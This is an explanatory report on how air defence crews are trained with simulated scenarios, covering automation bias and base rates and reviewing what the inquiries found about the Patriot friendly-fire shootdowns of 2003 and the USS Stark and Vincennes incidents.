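# Realistic scenarios and preparation for rare events in air defence crew training

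## What do air defence crews practise on, and what does a scenario contain?

Air defence protects people, forces and places from attack by aircraft and missiles. A modern unit has a radar, launchers, a computer that turns radar echoes into a picture of the sky, and a small crew who watch the picture and can fire on what it shows. In peacetime, most crews rarely or never face a real attack, so they learn the work from simulated air battles, or scenarios. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, told US Army commanders that scenarios make up most of the curriculum in advanced training.

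The content of those scenarios matters because the real radar picture also includes friendly fighters, airliners and occasionally objects that do not exist. A crew that misreads it may let an attacker through or mistakenly attack its own or allied forces, which is known as friendly fire. In 2003, American crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their system labelled both jets as missiles.

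Those crews operated Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and most of the public evidence on training concerns it. The system has a radar, an antenna mast, a power plant, several launchers and an engagement control station, where three soldiers sit (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the three roles, based on observations of crews at work. A tactical control officer, always a lieutenant in the crews observed, leads the crew and is responsible for protecting friendly aircraft in the sector. A tactical control assistant readies the launchers and presses the engage switch, and a communications operator handles reports and keeps the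 log.

### One track, from first echo to decision

When an aircraft flies towards the unit, the radar receives its echoes mixed with echoes from hills, rain and birds. Software joins the echoes that fit a single path into a track, which is the system's continuing record of one apparent object, with its position, speed, height and a label. Sometimes the software joins echoes that have no common source, and the screen shows a false track, or ghost track, that matches no real object. Two aircraft in close formation can also share one track.

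The system then classifies the track by judging what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's own transmissions). Identification is the judgement of whether the object is friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. The usual tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The crew therefore also compares the track with the flight corridors and heights in the day's orders and asks other units. A track is ambiguous when the available cues fit more than one identity or type. A mistake in classification easily leads to a mistake in identification,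 because once a friendly jet is labelled a ballistic missile, the crew is unlikely to ask whose pilot is in it.

Most of the Patriot soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did not consider identification a problem as long as they followed procedure, and some pointed out that no soldier has to identify a track alone. They expected trouble when the main communications link fails, when several tasks are urgent at once, or when an operator knows too little about how different objects move.

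The next decision is whether to engage. Rules of engagement and higher headquarters limit what the crew may fire at, and Graves and colleagues found that in some missions the rules fixed the procedure so tightly that the crew had little left to decide. When operators can use their judgement, each applies a response criterion, which is the amount of evidence they require before treating a track as hostile. An operator who requires little evidence risks friendly fire, but requiring more raises the risk of letting a missile through.

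The crew's share of this work depends on the mode. In manual operation the crew reads the sensor, judges the target's type and side, and fires. A soldier with a shoulder-launched Stinger missile, who follows the aircraft through a sight, still works much like this. In semi-automatic operation software builds the track, proposes the label and recommends a target, but an operator must approve before any missile is fired. In automatic operation the software also fires, and the operator can only break off the engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. Semi-automatic operation roughly matches level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and automatic operation roughly matches level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Patriot crews fought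 ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both Gulf wars because the missiles arrive so fast.

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and steps in when it is wrong. The characteristic failure is automation bias, which means accepting what an automated aid shows without adequately checking other evidence. Drzymala and colleagues had soldiers rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, while an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did. These rankings are opinions from small groups and do not measure how often anyone deferred to the machine.

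### What each kind of trainer reproduces

An embedded trainer is software that feeds simulated tracks to the crew's own operational consoles. *Lessons learned on Embedded Training Technology Program* (Rodriguez, Eifert and Plamondon, 2010) quotes the US Army's definition, under which such training can overlay the equipment's normal operating mode. The paper distinguishes training software that runs entirely on the equipment's own computers from training that needs removable hardware or a temporary cable connection, though its examples are tanks and armoured vehicles. Patriot had a fully built-in trainer by about 2000, according to *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, a chapter of a US Army field manual. Its crews could use it to practise detection, identification and engagement, including under jamming and other electronic countermeasures. The consoles and computers are real but the air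 picture is simulated, and other units and voices on the radio are present only if people elsewhere play their parts.

The same manual describes an embedded trainer for Sentinel, a short-range air defence radar, that also generated error messages for the operator to evaluate. This is useful practice, but a false track comes with no error message to alert the operator that something is wrong.

Crews using a stand-alone console simulator train in a classroom. The Patriot version of that period had eight copies of the operators' consoles and one instructor station, ran the tactical system's training software, and could represent up to four battalions. Judging by the manual's description, it had no radar, so computers had to supply the radar's output and the links to other units.

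Tabletop trainers reduce this further, to a desktop computer. Some run a moving air battle, but the one Graves and colleagues built shows the radar picture as a series of still images. It puts the data about a track on one page, where a real operator would collect them from several switches and menus. The soldier chooses a response and ranks the facts that led to it, and the program compares the answer with the consensus of a panel of experienced Patriot soldiers. The trainer has no sensor, tracking software or data links, and a person wrote every label on the screen.

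In a networked exercise, several crews fight the same simulated battle. Graves and colleagues observed two certification events of this kind, in which a battalion's coordination centre worked with three or more fire units while role players acted as higher headquarters over realistic communications links. The enemy and friendly aircraft were simulated, and the simulation's operators listened to the crews' radio talk and altered the battle as it went on. Each battle lasted 20 to 45 minutes, with three or four in a day. These short battles leave out the long uneventful periods of a deployment, where Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch.

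In live flying, crews track real aircraft on their own radar, with real transponders and, if other units take part, real data links and voice communication. The older manual includes a simple example, a dummy Stinger with which a gunner can track passing aircraft by eye, though it does not sound the tones that signal target acquisition and the IFF reply. For a larger system, the scenario is reduced to a flight plan in which friendly pilots play the enemy, and crews cannot fire at them. Unmanned aerial targets allow real shots, but only where a range permits them to fly.

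### Where the simulated data enter

Whether a trainer can show a fault depends largely on the step at which its simulated data enter the radar system. The table below is inferred from the order of those steps and does not describe any particular trainer.

| Point of entry | Real equipment still doing its work | Errors that can appear without a script |
|---|---|---|
| None: real aircraft in the air | The whole chain | Any, at moments nobody chooses |
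| Artificial echoes, ahead of signal processing | Signal processing, tracking, classification | False tracks, merged tracks, wrong labels |
| Separate detections, ahead of tracking | Tracking, classification | Merged or swapped tracks, wrong labels |
| Finished tracks with labels attached | Displays and engagement controls | None in the track or its label |

In the bottom row, the software that makes mistakes in real operations plays no part. The trainer delivers each track with a label already attached, and the label is correct unless someone wrote a wrong one. False tracks and misclassifications appear only if a scenario writer thinks of them. Graves and colleagues collected such ideas from Patriot specialists: a missile with the wrong label, bad data on a track, an enemy aircraft and a friendly one merged into a single track, and an enemy flying in a friendly corridor at a protected height.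 The scenario writer has to script each of these by hand.

Feeding in artificial echoes further upstream makes unforeseen errors possible but does not guarantee them. If the echoes are tidy, with no clutter, jamming or interference from a second radar, the real software will probably turn them into tidy, correctly labelled tracks. The Army's manual describes Patriot's embedded trainers as software inside the tactical system but does not specify the point of entry, so it does not establish which row applies to them.

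### A script, clean and ambiguous

For every track, a scenario script gives the time of appearance, the path, the true identity, the reply to IFF and the label on the crew's screen. It also contains the voice messages and the answers headquarters will give if the crew asks. For each injected fault, it gives the symptom, how to impose it and the response the evaluators expect. The evaluators need the true identities to score the run, but the trainees never see them.

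In the invented example below, a battery defends an airfield. The left-hand version is a clean scenario, a training run in which every threat looks like a threat and the automation labels it correctly.

| Script entry | Clean run | The same run made ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1, minute 0: friendly fighter returning | In its corridor at the ordered height; correct IFF reply; label "aircraft, friendly" | Short of fuel, outside the corridor, diving; broken transponder; label "anti-radiation missile, hostile" |
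| Track 2, minute 3: enemy fighter-bomber | Low, fast, straight for the airfield; no reply; label "aircraft, hostile" | In the friendly corridor at the ordered height; no reply; label "aircraft, unknown" |
| Track 3, minute 6: enemy ballistic missile | Label "ballistic missile, hostile" | No change |
| Track 4, minute 7: no object | Not in the script | False track; label "ballistic missile, hostile"; nothing on the neighbouring battery's radar |
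| Voice traffic | Headquarters confirms each hostile track | Main link fails at minute 2; on the backup, a neighbour mentions a fighter low on fuel |

The clean run doesn't show whether a crew checks the system's recommendations, because a crew that did nothing but approve them would get full marks. In the ambiguous run, the same crew would destroy the friendly fighter, fire a missile at empty air and quite possibly let the fighter-bomber reach the airfield.

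It still has a use for new crews. Hawley and Mares recommend that they begin with "No tricks and few ambiguities" until they have the basics, which gives them routine expertise. Adaptive expertise, the ability to handle situations that the practised routines do not fit, has to come from harder material, including unbriefed surprises, which are scenario events that trainees have not been told to expect. Hawley and Mares warn that trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses with the same group and begin to follow its script from memory.

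### Two mixes

Over months of training, a crew's scripts add up to a scenario distribution, which is the proportion of each kind of track and automation error the crew sees. It combines two mixes that can change separately. The mix in the sky is how many objects are friendly, neutral or hostile, and the label mix is how often the automation labels them correctly. In the invented example, the sky is nearly the same in both runs, with one friendly aircraft and two attackers. The automation gets all three labels right in the first run, but in the second it gets one right and two wrong and leaves one undecided.

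Both mixes affect how far a crew should trust a hostile label. Suppose a system labels every hostile track correctly but mislabels 2 per cent of friendly tracks as hostile. With 900 friendly tracks and 100 hostile ones, the crew sees 118 hostile labels, of which 18, or about 15 per cent, are wrong. With 100 friendly tracks and 900 hostile ones, only 2 of the 902 hostile labels are wrong. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which is how often something occurs in real operations before any evidence about the case at hand is considered. Training in which most tracks are hostile can therefore make hostile labels look far more reliable than they will be when most tracks are friendly, even if it reproduces the software's error rate accurately.

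Official difficulty levels do not necessarily reflect either mix. In the Patriot battalion whose programme Hawley and Mares examined, crews progressed from a low-intensity air battle at level 5 to a mid-intensity one at level 11 and a high-intensity one at level 16. Intensity depends on how much happens and how fast, so a crew could pass all three levels, with more attackers each time, without ever facing one that was mislabelled.

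## What had Patriot crews practised before the shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The three people aboard the aircraft died. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

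Several inquiries looked into the two shootdowns, and most found fault with training. Their published findings do not include the training scenarios or a count of the friendly or mislabelled tracks a crew had seen. The evidence on what crews had practised consists of a few sentences from each inquiry and the observations of a reporter who lived with a Patriot battalion before the war.

### The Tornado

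Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the small hours of 23 March, local time. In London it was still 22 March, the date most accounts give. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up a jet that had just begun to descend. The screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria for that label were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The jet fit them because it was descending towards its airfield and not answering IFF.

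The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the pilot and navigator no warning. Groundcrew had tested the Tornado's equipment successfully before the engines started. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the aircraft from being labelled a missile and engaged. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

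The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board did not publish how much of that minute the crew used, but it concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds, and puts the jet about 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time", when the missile hit it. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because covering 16 miles in a minute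 takes 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. The minute may be the time a real anti-radiation missile would have needed.

### The F/A-18

There is less public information about the second shootdown, on 2 April. US Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. The most detailed account is *Blue On Blue* by Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter. He had travelled with the battalion that fired, but he left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for what happened that night. His technical details also need some caution, because he says in one passage that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile, while the British board found that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

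Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing the official summary, reports that one Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending, and each unit's report made the others more confident.

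According to Riggs's sources, the second crew saw a ballistic missile symbol, marked to show that several batteries were tracking the object. The system had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the crew's own position. The crew could have opened another page of data to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could read it.

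The public accounts differ slightly on what the command centre ordered. The Post reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launched. That agrees with Riggs, whose sources said that readying the launchers triggered an automatic launch. The investigators also found that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no details.

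Central Command's summary, as these reports describe it, doesn't include a decision time to compare with the Tornado crew's minute. White's father told reporters that the interceptors destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch, but that figure measures the interceptors' flight, which began after the crew had made its decision.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too few people to consult, whereas the crew that shot down the F/A-18 was connected to other units that agreed with its mistake. The published accounts do not show whether the second battery reached its judgement independently or already had the command centre's missile track on its screen. If it already had the track, its agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A training scenario based on the Tornado shootdown would isolate the crew, while one based on the F/A-18 shootdown would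 need other units to confirm the wrong label.

### What the inquiries found about training

The British board wrote that Patriot crews learn to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It considered this crew fully trained, but on "recognising generic threats" rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on "identifying false alarms". This is the closest any of the public inquiries comes to describing the training scenarios. But training that "focused on" generic threats may still have included an occasional false alarm. The board also did not define a false alarm, which could mean a friendly aircraft labelled hostile, a ghost track or either. The full report might settle both points, but the published document is only a non-technical summary, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* page.

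The board had criticised training against generic threats, and the computer's criteria were also generic, covering missiles from all over the world. The crew's training therefore gave it little independent reason to question the computer's label. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. A crew that had studied Iraq's weapons might have been more suspicious of the label, although nobody could have been sure on the third day of the air campaign that Iraq would fire none.

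Central Command's investigation of the same shootdown attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing procedures. As reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the announcement of these findings does not mention training.

The US Army's own Board of Inquiry was much harsher, but its report is classified and only a few phrases are public, mostly through Hawley. The board criticised training for "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". These phrases describe how crews practised and the standard they reached, but not which tracks the scenarios contained.

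In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an internal paper from the Army's air defence school, Douglas (2003) wrote that problems with training and with connecting different systems "may have been a contributing factor" in the friendly fire. He wrote that Patriot units' focus on qualifying at Table VIII, one step in a series of gunnery tests, limited their ability to carry out their actual missions. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares examined a few years later, Table VIII completed the intermediate skills and the advanced ones began at Table IX. If the order was the same in 2003, units were concentrating on a test that did not cover the advanced skills.

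Douglas also reported that few people understood the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up or how they affected an air battle. An operator who does not know how broadly the computer defines a missile has little reason to doubt a symbol.

### False tracks that the trainer could not reproduce

False targets were an old problem for Patriot. In the 1991 Gulf War, a fault in the radar system caused crews to fire at phantom targets, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Riggs reported that ghost missile tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the 2003 invasion. *"HUNDREDS" OF PATRIOT FALSE ALARMS* (2004), which quotes him, adds that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to check a track with other batteries.

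In 2004 a claim circulated that operators had never trained on false ballistic missile tracks and that Patriot's embedded training software did not include them. It probably came from Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had criticised Patriot's performance since the 1991 war. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT class, also states that crews did not train for false targets in simulators of the operators' console. The slides give no evidence for this and list Postol's lecture notes as a reference, so the statement probably comes from him and should not count as independent evidence.

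Riggs's reporting supports the claim better because he saw some of this himself. Commanders and soldiers in Kuwait told his team that they had never seen anything like the ghost missiles. His team also attended briefings at which a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

This was one trainer with one battalion in early 2003. He may have meant only that he could not recreate these particular tracks, not that he could not show any false track. Scripting a ghost track is usually easy. It is harder to reproduce the small peculiarities that might let an operator tell a ghost from a real track, and nobody in Kuwait yet knew what those were. The battalion's soldiers were still trying to identify them when the war began.

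Both of the aircraft shot down were real objects with the wrong label, so practice on ghost tracks, which have no object behind them, would not necessarily have helped. Riggs's sources said that the F/A-18's symbol looked highly credible and did not resemble any false track the soldiers had seen. By then the battalion had weeks of experience with ghost tracks, more than most training courses could have offered. That experience may even have made the F/A-18's symbol more convincing, because it lacked the oddities the crew had learned to associate with an error.

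The battalion had also nearly made this same mistake before. In February 2003, Riggs's team was in its operations centre when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screens. A Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. It is unclear whether the crew that fired on White's jet two months later knew about the incident.

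A Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Douglas also recorded that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about anomalies. Even if the training software could not reproduce the tracks, a printed description would have given other crews some warning.

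### Why the test results did not reach the crews

Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss, the Texas base where the Army trained its air defenders. In the spring of 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. He was worried about what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than have each operator's actions on the night examined again. For the project, called Patriot Vigilance, a team including Hawley spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around the base and watching crews train.

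According to Hawley's report, Patriot's designers automated one function after another and gave little thought to what remained for the operators, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers kept looking for a technical solution but did not fully correct the problem in later versions. Meanwhile, operator training, written tactics and units' standing procedures did not reflect these known errors.

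Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made its users less inclined to question whether it could confuse aircraft with missiles, and they continued to believe it would not. Training by drill did not challenge that belief. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control station and the battalion's command centre. Hawley thought that by the time the war started, crews were ready to accept whatever the system recommended. He warned against blaming them, because they largely did what their training and the branch's culture had taught them.

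Somebody in the Army knew from the tests that Patriot could mislabel a track, but a scenario writer who did not know this would have had no reason to script a mislabelled jet. Scenarios without such errors would then have resulted from ignorance rather than a deliberate choice. This is an inference from Hawley's account, which describes how information flowed but does not list the scenarios used.

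Unlike most outside commentators, Hawley's team had read the classified inquiries. But it worked backwards from two known disasters, and its model, which Hawley described as a broad conceptual explanation, could not show how crews with better information would have performed. Hawley's account and the British board's use almost identical words to describe a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hawley took several of his unattributed quotations from the classified inquiries, and the British and American investigators had shared information openly. The two accounts may well repeat a single finding.

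### The call for unbriefed surprises

The most specific recommendation on scenarios came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its Patriot task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, published a summary of its conclusions. It found that a largely automatic system, with crews trained to trust the software, would have suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

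The public summary does not describe what that training should contain. The full report is classified, but Hawley quotes an unclassified sentence in which the task force recommended upgrading Patriot's training and simulations so that crews could train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The recommendation implies that the simulators of the time could not run such scenarios or ran them badly, which fits what the Raytheon trainer said in Kuwait. It does not establish that such training would have prevented either shootdown.

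Hawley and Mares took up the recommendation but warned that adding the events of 2003 to the next set of scenarios would not be enough, because those events were examples of a much larger class and the next war would bring different ones. The F/A-18 shootdown supports their point, since the crew's familiarity with one kind of false track did not keep it from making a different kind of error.

They also wanted crews to remember that the system is right most of the time. According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the crew was out of contact with the command centre. The crew had the authority to fire but did not, because it no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so this was the right decision, but the crew would have been just as suspicious of a real missile.

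The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists improvements such as satellite radios, better classification software and updated tactics and procedures, but gives little space to training. The Army stated that operators already received plenty of training in a "highly realistic" environment, which is hard to reconcile with how its own Board of Inquiry judged the crews.

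### How much difference would better scenarios have made?

The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado and did not rank them. It treated training and firing doctrine as one factor. The other seven were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

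The case for blaming IFF is stronger than the case for blaming scenarios, at least for the Tornado. The board was definite that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and made no comparable statement about a different training programme. A silent transponder was also foreseeable from exercises. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe since the early 1990s. It is not public whether the operators who took part learned to treat a missing reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, or whether the failures were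 only reported as equipment problems.

Training could have helped most by teaching crews to wait before firing. The system would probably have stopped labelling the Tornado a missile if the crew had waited, and practice with labels that change after a few seconds might have taught operators to use the time they had. But the crew's doctrine was to engage early and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence, so a scenario that rewarded waiting would have contradicted both. The Army would have had to change the doctrine along with the scenarios, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

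The F/A-18 case allows a rough comparison between two Patriot crews. About 100 miles to the south, another crew saw the track of White's companion aircraft change from unknown to ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Both crews came from the same Army branch and shared its training culture. The crew that waited was farther from the front and had more time, which suggests that circumstances mattered a good deal. It may also have had better officers or different practice, and two crews are far too few to separate these explanations.

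Critics complained that Patriot training was too routine, but in this case somebody violated launch procedures. More ambiguous scenarios would not obviously have prevented that, unless it happened because the crew had never practised the procedures under so much pressure and confusion.

A detailed reconstruction might have answered some of these questions, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown. Riggs's team had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

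## What had warship crews practised before the shootdowns of 1988 and 2024?

The cruiser USS Vincennes had working data recorders when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, unlike the Patriot battalion in the F/A-18 case, so the US Navy could compare what the ship's computers showed with what the crew reported. Unlike the published Patriot inquiries, the Navy's inquiry also listed the exercises the crew had completed before deploying. Much less is public about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024.

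The Vincennes crew went to the Persian Gulf a year after the crew of USS Stark had made the opposite mistake by failing to defend their ship.

### USS Stark and the rules that followed

A warship's crew monitor the surrounding airspace from the combat information centre, where a tactical action officer directs the defence when the captain is elsewhere. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the watch on the frigate Stark tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter as it flew down the Gulf. The fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship, killing 37 of the crew.

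According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's report on the attack, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, the watch assumed that the jet would fly past harmlessly, no closer than 11 nautical miles, and organised itself to collect data for a report required afterwards. Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Time reported that the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, but that a better response could have made one less likely.

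The watch had reasons for its assumption. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the Navy's inquiry, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months. Those missions had struck 40 ships, but no American warship. Iraqi jets flew over American warships every day, and the crews of US radar aircraft did not label them hostile. However, briefings had warned of an attack by mistake. At 21:03 a radar operator asked permission to send the jet a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the watch missed the jet's turn towards the ship. The first missile hit at 21:09.

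False alarms had also affected how the crew used their equipment. One operator had switched off the audible warning for incoming missiles, saying it went off too easily. The captain normally kept Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can engage missiles automatically, in manual mode. He told reporters that in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

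Stark's watch required a great deal of evidence before treating an Iraqi track as hostile, which seemed reasonable because such tracks rarely were. Scenarios that copied the real traffic exactly would have taught them the same habit. To prepare them for 17 May, a scenario writer would have had to include attacks by familiar aircraft far more often than they really occurred.

Crews with this experience could still avoid the mistake. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself when the aircraft was 39 miles away, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, and put a missile on the launcher.

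This evidence concerns briefings and daily experience rather than air defence drills. Sharp found that the team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated", which suggests that skills had faded but does not show what the crew had practised. *Stark Was Ready* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1988) criticises the ship's drills as never challenging enough, but only in relation to damage control after a hit.

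After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised them in his endorsement of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. Sharp had found that the existing rules already allowed Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit, so the revision probably changed the emphasis more than it changed what commanders were allowed to do.

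Every ship that arrived afterwards was briefed on the rules and on past incidents. Vincennes also held three exercises on the rules of engagement between 6 and 20 May 1988, but the published inquiry does not describe the tracks in them or how often the right answer was to hold fire. The rules and briefings therefore show a shift towards earlier engagement, but a similar shift in the scenarios can only be inferred. Fogarty listed the Stark incident among the reasons the Vincennes captain decided to fire, but the captain held his fire at 20 miles, where he had said he would engage.

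### What Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

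The table compares the ship's recordings from around the time it fired with a message it sent more than nine hours later. Civil and military aircraft both use IFF Mode 3, but only military aircraft use Mode 2. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters were using Mode 2 code 1100.

| | Ship's recordings | Ship's later message |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100; Mode 3, code 6675 |
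| Height | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | 211 degrees | 185 degrees |

Almost every error made the airliner look more like an attacking fighter. A course of 185 degrees from the position given in the message pointed straight at the ship, while the recorded course would have taken the aircraft past it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out similar errors in Crowe's first public account, which described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its corridor. The aircraft had stayed inside the corridor, though more than three miles from the centreline.

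Fogarty traced the IFF error to the way the identification supervisor used his equipment. The supervisor had to adjust by hand the distance at which his IFF unit interrogated aircraft. He set it for the airliner's position at Bandar Abbas and left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could then have replied, because the atmosphere that day carried radio signals unusually far.

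The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the track on a large screen. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the label was a human judgement, but anyone who looked at the screen afterwards saw it as part of the air picture.

The error about height is harder to explain. Crew members read out heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in successive radio warnings to the aircraft, which matched the ship's data. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, one of the console operators, began reporting over the internal voice network that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air warfare adviser had a similar console but passed the reports on without checking them, and testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who made them. The captain decided to fire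 within about 30 seconds of the first report.

The crew believed one another rather than the automated system, which had the right height, so this was not automation bias. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the system had been his only source.

### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

Because the testimony differed from the recordings, Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Based on their conclusions, he suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting new information to fit what he already believed. After the IFF report, the coordinator was convinced that the track was an F-14. Each unanswered warning seemed to confirm this, and he may have unconsciously rejected evidence of a climb because it did not fit an attack. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took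 on a leading role, and the rest of the team accepted his reports.

The "scenario" in this explanation is what the operator believed was happening, which need not have come from a training script. General George Crist of US Central Command listed what had influenced the air warfare adviser: an intelligence warning about the 4 July holiday, F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas, an earlier F-14 that had used the same IFF code, an Iranian patrol aircraft that could have been helping an attacker, and the battle with the gunboats. He did not list any exercise. Training may have made the scenario easier to believe, but the inquiry did not establish this.

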